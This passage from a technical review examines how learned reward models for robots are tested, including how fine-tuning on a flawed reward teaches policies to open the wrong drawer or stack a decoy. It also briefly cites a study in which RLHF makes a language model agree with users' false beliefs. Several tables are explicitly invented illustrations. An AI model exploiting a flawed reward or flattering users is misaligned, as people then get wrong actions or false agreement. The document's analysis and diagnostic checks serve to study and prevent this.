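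On X-MAGICAL, policies learned as fast or faster with XIRL's reward than with the ground-truth reward, even on bodies missing from XIRL's training videos. Because the test scores policies by the ground-truth reward, no other reward can lead to a better policy than the best one for that reward. A learned reward can come out ahead only when the ground-truth run hasn't yet found its best policy, so this result can't show that XIRL recovered the true goal or a better one.

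This happens easily with a sparse reward, which gives a robot moving at random almost no information. XIRL's reward can rise as the robot nears a block and starts pushing it in the right direction. This guidance can help even if the reward is highest in slightly the wrong place.

In the invented results below, a learned reward reaches its maximum while one block is still on the edge of the zone. Each number is the average fraction of blocks swept into the zone.

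| Training steps | Learned reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 500,000 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

If training stopped at 500,000 steps, the learned reward would seem to match the ground truth. The difference appears with longer training. A quicker check is to continue training a good policy, originally trained on the ground-truth reward, on the learned reward. If its true success falls, the learned reward is higher for something other than finishing the task.

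Some researchers deliberately use a learned reward only as guidance. Krack and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight simulated tasks and gave the robot a success signal in every run. They added their learned reward, Rewarding DINO, as a shaping bonus, using it as Φ. In principle, such a bonus can't change which policy is best, though they point out that this guarantee doesn't strictly hold for a reward based on images, because an image may not show the whole state. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, also combined each learned reward with a success signal in their simulated experiments.

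Adding a success signal to the transferred reward is a sensible way to train a robot when that signal is reliable. But it makes the transfer test much easier to pass, because the success signal corrects a reward that points to the wrong goal. XIRL trained its policies in X-MAGICAL without a success signal, but used one in its original pushing task.

### Finding the cause of a failure

If a policy trained on the transferred reward fails, the reward may be wrong, the learning algorithm may not have found the behaviour that the reward favours, or the new body may be unable to do the task. The most useful way to tell these apart is to train another policy on the ground-truth reward, with the same body, algorithm and training budget. If that policy succeeds, the body can do the task and the algorithm can learn it, so the next thing to check is the transferred reward.

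If the policy trained on the ground-truth reward succeeds and the one trained on the transferred reward fails, the tester can score episodes from both with the transferred reward. If the failed policy scores higher, the transferred reward ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one, and a better algorithm would only find the wrong behaviour faster. If the successful policy scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly but doesn't lead the robot to the right behaviour. It may be nearly flat at the start, be too noisy, or peak at an intermediate state that the robot has to leave before it can finish.

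If the policy trained on the ground-truth reward also fails, the cause is less clear, especially if that reward is sparse. A person can try steering the robot through the task by remote control to check whether its body can do the task.

| Ground-truth policy | Further check | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Transferred reward scores the failed policy higher | The reward prefers the wrong behaviour |
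| Succeeds | Transferred reward scores the successful policy higher | The reward is hard to learn from |
| Fails | A person can steer the body to success | Exploration or the training budget |
| Fails | No one can steer the body to success | The body or the time limit |

The last row isn't proof, because a clumsy remote control could also cause the failure. In X-MAGICAL, the way the demonstrations were made shows that every body can do the task and that soft actor-critic can learn it from the ground-truth reward.

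Krack and colleagues provide a real example of the third row. They trained policies with their learned reward, a detailed hand-written reward and a reward for success alone, for up to a million steps each. None of the policies solved the assembly task. Without the other two runs, this failure would have looked like a weakness of the learned reward. The robot can evidently do the task, because the researchers collected their training data with expert policies. Most likely, the learning algorithm couldn't find the solution in the time allowed with its standard settings.

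Another option is to choose tasks where exploration is known to work, as Liang and colleagues did when they compared versions of Robometer on closing a drawer and closing a microwave. A failure would then suggest a problem with the learned reward. But such tasks can show only how much a reward speeds up learning. They leave out the tasks that no robot would solve without guidance, where a learned reward would be most valuable.

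### Starting from a pretrained policy

Training from scratch is rarely practical on a physical robot. At X-MAGICAL's eight steps per second, the gripper's 500,000 steps would take more than 17 hours of continuous movement, plus the time to put the blocks back. In 2026, researchers often start from a pretrained policy that sometimes succeeds at the task and use the learned reward to improve it.

Robometer's best-known result comes from this kind of training. A Franka arm had to lift a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a table. The large pretrained policy π0 succeeded in 20% of attempts. After 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, or about 40 minutes, the success rate was 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. In a second task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each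 figure comes from 20 attempts.

Liang and colleagues left π0 unchanged. π0 turns random noise into a short sequence of arm movements, and different noise gives different movements. A method called DSRL trains a small new policy to choose the noise. This steering policy starts untrained, but π0 converts even its random choices into purposeful movements, such as reaching for objects. The steering policy also receives some of π0's internal features, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret the scene from scratch.

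Much of the new policy's success may therefore come from the starting policy. It succeeds in one attempt out of five from the beginning, so the reward mostly has to favour behaviour that already occurs. The starting policy also limits which behaviours are tried during training. A policy trained from scratch can try anything the motors allow, and may learn to park on the empty zone if that earns a high reward. A steered π0 may never try this, so a reward with that fault could pass the test. Liang and colleagues in Singapore make a related point in their survey of reward models, that a reward needs to be more accurate the harder a policy optimises against it.

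The bowl experiment doesn't test transfer to a new body either. The arm, gripper and cameras followed the setup of the DROID dataset, which was part of the training data for both Robometer and π0. The task and the cluttered table were new.

Even the comparison with RoboReward depends on how well each model detects task completion, as well as on the quality of its step-by-step reward. At each step, the robot received −1 plus the model's score between 0 and 1, and the episode ended when the model detected success. RoboReward's success detections were wrong 45 times and right 6 times. The false detections often came after the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer's detections were right all 18 times. Many of RoboReward's episodes therefore stopped early and trained the robot to repeat a mistake. This is a serious fault in a model that has to run without supervision. But testing which model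 gives better guidance during the task would require people to decide when episodes end for both models.

### How much would a plain success signal have done?

A rise from 20% to 85% also needs a control, because almost any reasonable reward might improve a policy that already succeeds sometimes. Yang and colleagues ran one, using DSRL to steer π0 on a two-armed robot with three rewards. These were a plain success signal, Robometer's reward, and their own reward, RARM, which compares the robot's recent movement with one successful demonstration and rewards only progress it can match confidently. The table gives successes out of 30 after 90 training episodes.

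| Task | π0 alone | Success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Robometer's reward doubled the success rate on the drawer task, from 10 to 20, but the plain success signal reached 23, so the doubling alone is not good evidence for the reward. On the hand-over task, Robometer's reward did much worse than the success signal. Across all four tasks, it was slightly ahead after 30 episodes, with 37 successes out of 120 against 32, but behind after 90 episodes, with 54 against 64. That would fit a reward that helps early in training and later holds the policy back, although differences of this size could also be chance.

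These figures come from the developers of a competing reward, who may have tuned their own method more carefully. Still, the success signal is a control that favours neither model, and any study that fine-tunes a policy could include it. A learned reward is useful when the robot rarely succeeds by chance. In the clothes-folding task, the robot almost never completed a fold by accident, so it could learn little from the success signal, while RARM could reward a partial fold.

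### Fine-tuning on a body that is new to the reward

Robometer's clearest policy result on a held-out body comes from the SO-101 arm. Liang and colleagues trained a policy for it by offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions itself. For putting bread in an oven, the recordings were 30 successes and 45 failures by the SO-101. For putting a bowl on a plate in a cluttered scene, they were 20 successes and 15 failures, plus recordings of two other tasks. Robometer's reward beat the best alternative by a factor of about 2.4, and the alternatives included a plain success signal.

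This is real evidence that the reward is useful on a new arm, and it has the control that the bowl experiment lacks. But it is an easier test than retraining from scratch, because the algorithm mostly learns to imitate the better recorded actions and has little opportunity to discover new behaviour that the reward scores wrongly. The researchers tried three discount factors for each reward and reported the best policy, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high. The comparison between rewards is still reasonably fair because they did this for every reward.

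A fine-tuning experiment can become a proper transfer test with a few changes. The reward's training data should exclude the robot, though the starting policy may know it. Every run should begin from the same starting policy and use the same number of episodes. The experiment should compare the transferred reward, the same reward model after extra training on the new robot's recordings (the same-body reward), and a success signal as the control. The transfer score is calculated as before. If success reaches 0.80 with the transferred reward, 0.85 with the same-body reward and 0.65 with the success signal, the score is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The starting policy's own success rate, say 0.20, should also be reported, but using it as the control would raise the score to 0.92 and credit the reward with gains that a success signal could have produced.

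A good result would support the claim that the reward can improve a policy that already partly works on the new body, but it wouldn't show that the reward can train a policy from scratch. If a body is so unusual that no existing policy can operate it, the only way to run the test is to train from scratch, most likely in simulation.

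## Checking what the newly trained policy does

A success rate counts all failures as zero, whether the robot never reaches the cabinet or opens the wrong drawer. If a reward is wrong enough, comparing it with the success rate still exposes the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judging a simulated nut-assembly task produced so many false positives that its reward rose during training while the policy never solved the task. A reward that teaches a wrong action along with the task is harder to notice because the success rate also rises.

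### The wrong drawer

The clearest example is Luo and colleagues' middle-drawer task. The cabinet's upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if it opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The researchers read both distances from the simulator.

The starting policy was trained on demonstrations, without any learned reward. Of its 512 attempts, 17.2% succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The researchers then fine-tuned it with several rewards, using the same algorithm and amount of training for each. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

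| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged only by success, all four rewards appear to have worked. The last row is the control, and it shows that the same policy can learn the task without picking up the wrong drawer, so the learned rewards must be causing the extra failures. Each of the five training runs with Robometer's success score increased wrong-object failures by at least 9 points, whereas no run with true completion increased them by more than about 4.

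These figures still miss some cases where the robot wrongly opens the upper drawer, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across all attempts, the share that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer's score and 5.0 points with true completion. It is therefore worth counting this unwanted action in successful attempts too.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Policies trained with true completion as the reward had 10.0% wrong-object failures and 20.0% success. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points, which is good evidence that training with Robometer leads to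 more of these failures, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Why both outcomes grow

Fine-tuning often maximises the reward while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, π₀:

maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL measures the difference between the two policies' behaviour, and β sets the penalty for that difference. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best policy for this objective has a simple form:

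π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Each attempt τ that the starting policy might make becomes more or less likely depending on its reward. Let k = 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger optimisation, and let p₀(c) be the share of the starting policy's attempts that end in outcome c. Adding up the weights of all attempts with that outcome gives

p_k(c) = p₀(c) · E[exp(kr) | c] / E[exp(kr)]

Both averages are over the starting policy's attempts. When k is small, exp(kr) is close to 1 + kr, and the formula becomes

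p_k(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + k(r̄_c − r̄))

where r̄_c is the mean reward of attempts with outcome c and r̄ is the mean of all attempts. Under light optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. A wrong-object failure doesn't have to outscore a success. It only has to outscore the average attempt, and the average attempt by a weak policy is poor.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the mean for the other failures, most of which made little progress, was about 0.18. The last column of the table below applies the approximation with k = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration.

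| Outcome | Share at the start | Mean reward minus overall mean | Share after light optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | −0.14 | 64.0% |

Training makes successes and wrong-object failures more common and other failures less common. The researchers repeated the experiment from a second starting policy and compared the same test episodes before and after training. Across five training runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

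To predict the size of the changes, Luo and colleagues applied the full exponential formula to the original 512 attempts and increased k until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over eight Robometer runs including three repeats, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula may have underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures because it can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas fine-tuning also creates new behaviour.

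The same condition appears in work on chatbots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light optimisation makes a language model agree with users' false beliefs more often if answers that agree have a higher mean reward than answers that correct the user. They also warn that mean rewards can mislead under strong optimisation, when a few answers with very high rewards can dominate.

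Luo and colleagues observed something similar in a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, some of which led to high-scoring wrong-object failures. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A falling success rate is easy to spot, but in the main experiments wrong-object failures rose alongside success from the first checkpoint, so stopping early would not have solved the problem.

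### When two outcomes compete directly

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt. In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube sits nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and when the researchers swapped the red cube with a similar-looking decoy, it usually kept reaching for the same place. In this task, stacking the decoy therefore replaces stacking the target, so we should compare the mean rewards of those two outcomes.

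Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position. With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73, and training eliminated wrong-object stacks.

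The robot probably learned to take the cube from the second position rather than to follow the instruction. Testing only the swapped layout could have hidden this, because the right cube was in the second position there. At least one test layout should therefore put the target in a position that the policy or the reward is biased against.

The swapped layout also shows how the prediction can go wrong. Its decoy stacks scored well above the mean of all attempts (0.34), so the rule for the drawer task would have predicted an increase. Before predicting a change, testers need to know which outcomes replace each other, and swapping the objects is a practical way to find out.

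### How a good accuracy score hides the problem

Robometer's accuracy of about 85% on the starting policy's drawer attempts is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.850. If there are no ties, this is the share of success-failure pairs in which Robometer scores the success higher. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

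The overall figure is a weighted average. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures. Then

A(S,F) = λ A(S,W) + (1 − λ) A(S,N)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Here λ is 72/424, or 0.17, and A(S,N) is 0.914, so the average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76. The easy failures are so common that they determine most of the result.

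This is compatible with *RoboReward*, which found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of policies trained with it on three simulated tasks. That experiment measured success, not the kinds of failure that remained. A more accurate reward may well produce more successes and still lead the policy to learn a particular mistake.

Changing the instruction is an easy way to look for the cause. Luo and colleagues rescored drawer recordings as if the robot had been told to pick up a cup, and Robometer's mean scores fell to about 0.01. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, recordings in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while failures in which it had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently distinguished a drawer task from a cup task, but not the top drawer from the middle one. RoboReward-8B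 made the same mistake.

Liang and colleagues reported that their real robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object when trained on Robometer's reward. But the model may distinguish objects that look different more easily than three drawers in one cabinet. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence that a reward can identify the right object in another.

### A check before training

The condition for growth depends only on the starting policy's attempts, so a tester can check it before any reinforcement learning:

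1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

In Luo and colleagues' studies, this check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can label the attempts automatically. On a real robot, a person can label a few hundred attempts by watching the videos. Checking the starting policy's 120 trials on the Franka would also have revealed a warning sign, since Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials.

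The table shows all nine studies in which the researchers ran the check. "Re-rendered" refers to a repaired reward that the next part explains.

| Task and reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for competing attempts | Flagged? | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
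| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
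| Stacking, target first, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The study with two decoy colours added a distinctly blue decoy, which Robometer scored low. The policy tended to choose the same position with either decoy, and with the blue decoy added, the target's position had the higher score overall.

The check gave the right answer every time, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The small rise in the fifth row doesn't count against the check, because training on true completion produced a similar rise. These results strongly support the mechanism, but we can't tell from nine studies of two tasks by one team how often the check would fail elsewhere. The check also finds only mistakes that someone has thought to label. If nobody had defined opening the upper drawer as a separate outcome, those attempts would have been counted with the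 other failures.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, Luo and colleagues change it to remove the credit that a policy earns by moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt, the simulator restores the stored scene for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores, returns the unnamed objects to their starting positions and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed.

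In the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking layout where policies trained with Robometer had learned to choose the wrong object, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks fell to zero. On the real arm, the repaired drawer policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies and had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

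Two controls help explain the improvement. Rendering the final scenes again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset, not the new images. Setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm made the drawer policy much worse. The starting policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so this rule removed the reward for nearly every success.

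The repair needs a simulator that can restore the scene and move its objects, so it can't be used when training on a physical robot. It can also hide damage. If a robot knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the re-rendered frames still show the vase upright, so a tester should measure collisions separately.

For a physical robot, a small success classifier may be more practical. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts from the drawer task and used its output as the reward for the second starting policy. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave about the same result. But the classifier works for only one task, and a general reward model should avoid the need to label new attempts for each task.

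### Mistakes with the right object

A robot can also handle the right object badly. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments of real robot attempts at 723 tasks. The models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which prompted GPT-5 in this study. They measured each model's pairwise accuracy on attempts at the same task, where guessing would be expected to score 50%.

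The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

Tian and colleagues argue that reward models need more recordings of bad behaviour. They tested this by adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% even on tool use and pouring. The examples came from the tasks under test, so the gains might be smaller on a new task. The study also didn't train policies, so it shows that the rewards favour some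 bad behaviour but not whether a policy would learn it. Luo and colleagues' check could help to show this if testers labelled spills and collisions as separate outcomes.

The labels should come from people or the simulator, because another model may make the same mistakes as the reward. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, and RoboReward-8B reached 0.62. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to label the attempt a success, which is the worst kind of error for this purpose. Newer models may do better, but a tester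 would need to compare their labels with human ones before relying on them.

### Repeating the check for each body

Luo and colleagues did not test transfer to a new robot body. But we can infer fairly directly from their formula that the check should be repeated for each body, because the formula depends on the starting policy's mix of outcomes and different bodies fail in different ways.

Suppose a reward for X-MAGICAL gives 0.9 for finishing the sweep, 0.5 for parking on the empty goal zone and 0.1 for leaving the blocks untouched, whichever robot body is shown. The starting policies below are invented.

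| Body | Finished | Parked | Untouched | Mean reward | Parking at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.62 | Becomes rarer |
| Gripper | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.22 | Becomes more common |

The reward gives each outcome the same score for both bodies, so any test on recordings would show perfect transfer. However, it passes the check with the long stick but fails it with the gripper, because parking scores lower than the long stick's average attempt and higher than the gripper's. If training goes well and the gripper's average rises above 0.5, parking should start to decline. A short training run could end before then and leave a policy that parks more often than it did at the start.

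In a real test, the scores would probably change as well. A gripper may cover more of the goal zone than a stick, or hold a block inside the zone without releasing it. These outcomes need their own labels. Watching a few dozen attempts by the new body is a sensible way to find them.

The check is less useful when training starts from scratch. A policy that moves at random may never finish the task or park on the zone, and the formula can't predict how much more common an outcome will become if it never occurs in the starting attempts. One option, which still needs testing, is to pause training when the policy first moves blocks and run the check on its attempts at that point.

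The final policy's attempts need the same labels, and so do those of the policies trained on the same-body and ground-truth rewards. If the gripper parks in 20% of attempts after training on the transferred reward and 19% after training on the same-body reward, the fault probably lies in how the method learns rewards. If the same-body figure is 2%, the change of body is the more likely cause.

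## How many bodies, cameras and training runs a claim needs

In XIRL's main experiment, Zakka and colleagues trained five policies for each of four held-out bodies and evaluated each policy over 50 episodes. This gives 1,000 scored attempts at the end of training for one learned reward, but they come from only 20 training runs and four bodies, three of which are sticks. The sample size is 1,000, 20 or 4, depending on the claim.

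Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how well one trained policy works from new starting positions, and using more seeds shows how much the result changes when training is repeated. Neither shows what would happen with another robot or camera, so it is wrong to count 1,000 episodes on one robot as 1,000 independent data points about new bodies. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes the same mistake with 100 cells from each of two rats, one treated and one untreated. Counting the cells as 200 independent data points is wrong because the effect of the treatment can't be separated from ordinary differences between the two rats.

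A formula shows how much each kind of repetition helps. Suppose a tester wants to estimate a reward's average result over many possible bodies, using B bodies, S seeds per body and E episodes per seed. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is

SE = √(σ_B²/B + σ_S²/(BS) + σ_E²/(BSE))

where σ_B, σ_S and σ_E are the standard deviations between bodies, seeds and episodes. The table uses invented values of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.45 for these, with 50 episodes per seed.

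| Bodies | Seeds per body | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.075 |

Doubling the number of seeds hardly reduces the error, and with four bodies, even unlimited seeds would leave an error of 0.100. Adding one body reduces the error more than adding 20 training runs on the existing bodies.

### What five seeds can show about one body

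Seeds matter most for a claim about a particular body. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, calls a result from one seed an anecdote. XIRL's five seeds are much better, but its figures make the results look more certain than they are because the shaded bands extend only half a standard deviation either side of the mean. With five seeds, a 95% interval based on Student's t-distribution extends 1.24 standard deviations either side, about two and a half times as far. If the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the band runs from 0.60 to 0.80 and the interval from 0.45 to 0.95. If the bands for two methods just fail to overlap, a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a difference.

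A permutation test doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. It measures how often a random relabelling of the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If every run with one reward does better than every run with the other, only that division and its mirror image are as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Luo and colleagues reported this value when they compared wrong-drawer failures after five training runs that used Robometer as the reward and five that used true completion. This is good evidence about their robot and task, but a similar result on X-MAGICAL's gripper would support a claim only about that gripper.

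| Runs per reward | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

Three runs per reward can therefore never reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in this test. Testing many combinations of body and camera increases the number of runs needed. Four bodies and three cameras give 12 comparisons. If the rewards were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at 0.05 would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction, one of the remedies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 here. Reaching that threshold takes at least six runs per reward for each combination.

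If all five policies train on the same frozen encoder, the spread across policy seeds also leaves out the effect of retraining the encoder, which might produce a better or worse reward from the same videos. Training an encoder takes half an hour or less, so a new test can train a fresh one for every seed.

### One failing body inside a good average

In the invented results below, each number is the average fraction of blocks a policy sweeps into the zone after training on the transferred reward.

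| Seed | Long stick | Medium stick | Short stick | Gripper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

No body scores close to 0.71, and the reward fails on the gripper every time, even though the 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.72 makes the last column look very reliable. Reports should therefore give each body's result and name the worst one, alongside its same-body reference.

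The interquartile mean, a popular summary statistic, makes this problem worse. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They developed their advice on benchmarks such as a set of 26 Atari games, where one extraordinary score can distort an ordinary mean. Here, the lowest quarter of the 20 runs is exactly the five gripper runs, so the interquartile mean is 0.89 and excludes the gripper's failure entirely. The method is better suited to seeds within one body. With eight seeds, for instance, it averages the middle four, which limits the influence of one unlucky run.

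### Resampling the bodies

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap resamples the existing results with replacement thousands of times and calculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. Their standard version resamples the runs within each task and keeps the tasks fixed. Applied to the table, it again gives 0.70 to 0.72, which is a sensible estimate of where the average would fall if someone repeated the experiment on the same four bodies.

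For a claim about new bodies, the tester should first draw four bodies with replacement and then draw seeds within each. *Antipsychotic drugs selectively decorrelate long-range interactions in deep cortical layers* describes the same two-step resampling for mice and recording sessions. Applied to the table's results, this method widens the interval to about 0.31 to 0.94. Agarwal and colleagues also found much wider intervals when they resampled the Atari games as well as the runs.

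This interval reflects the uncertainty better, but four bodies are too few for it to be reliable. About 32% of the redrawn samples contain no gripper, and none can contain a body outside the original four. If the gripper had scored 0.90, the interval would have been very narrow, even though the reward might still fail on a hand or a scoop. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to grouped data in economics, warns that standard errors based on a few groups tend to be too small, sometimes much too small.

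Bootstrapping the seeds of a single body has the same weakness. On Atari, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs per game to come close to their stated 95% reliability. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the bootstrap generally needs more data than Student's t to give a tight interval. With five seeds, it is better to plot all five results and add a t interval if they look roughly symmetrical.

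### How many bodies are enough?

Suppose one reward beats another on all four X-MAGICAL bodies. If the two rewards were equally likely to win on any body, this would happen with probability (1/2)⁴, so a one-sided sign test gives p = 1/16, or about 0.06. No result on four bodies can give a lower p-value in this test, however many seeds the tester runs. A win on a fifth body would lower p to 1/32, or about 0.03.

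Showing that a reward works on most new bodies takes many more test bodies. If the reward would fail on a fraction q of possible bodies, it would succeed on all n randomly chosen bodies with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with success on all n bodies.

| Bodies tested, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
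|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |

Even these figures are optimistic for X-MAGICAL, because its designers didn't draw the bodies at random. The three sticks are so similar that success on one makes success on the others likely. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, three sticks would provide about as much evidence as 1.15 independent ones, by the usual formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The four experiments also overlap, since any two of XIRL's training sets share two of their three bodies.

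For robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) similarly proposes 20 unseen objects for a rough screening and 93 for an estimate accurate to about 10 percentage points, because repeated attempts with one object can't replace tests on more objects. Few laboratories have 93 robot bodies. A simulator can generate variants, but 93 stick-shaped bodies that differ only in length would support a claim only about stick-shaped bodies. For most studies, the realistic choice is to name the bodies tested and make no estimate for robots in general.

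A claim about new camera positions also depends on how many positions the test covers. Three cameras on four bodies give 12 combinations but only three camera positions. In a simulator, though, a tester can score recordings from hundreds of positions, then retrain policies on a few of them, including the one with the worst scores.

### Recent advice on robot trials

Much of the statistical guidance from 2025 and 2026 concerns how many attempts it takes to compare two finished policies. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that after ten episodes, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

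By these standards, some results in earlier sections are uncertain. On the bowl task, Robometer had 17 successes in 20 attempts (85%) and RoboReward had 11 in 20 (55%). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The difference may well be real, but 20 attempts each are too few to be confident of it.

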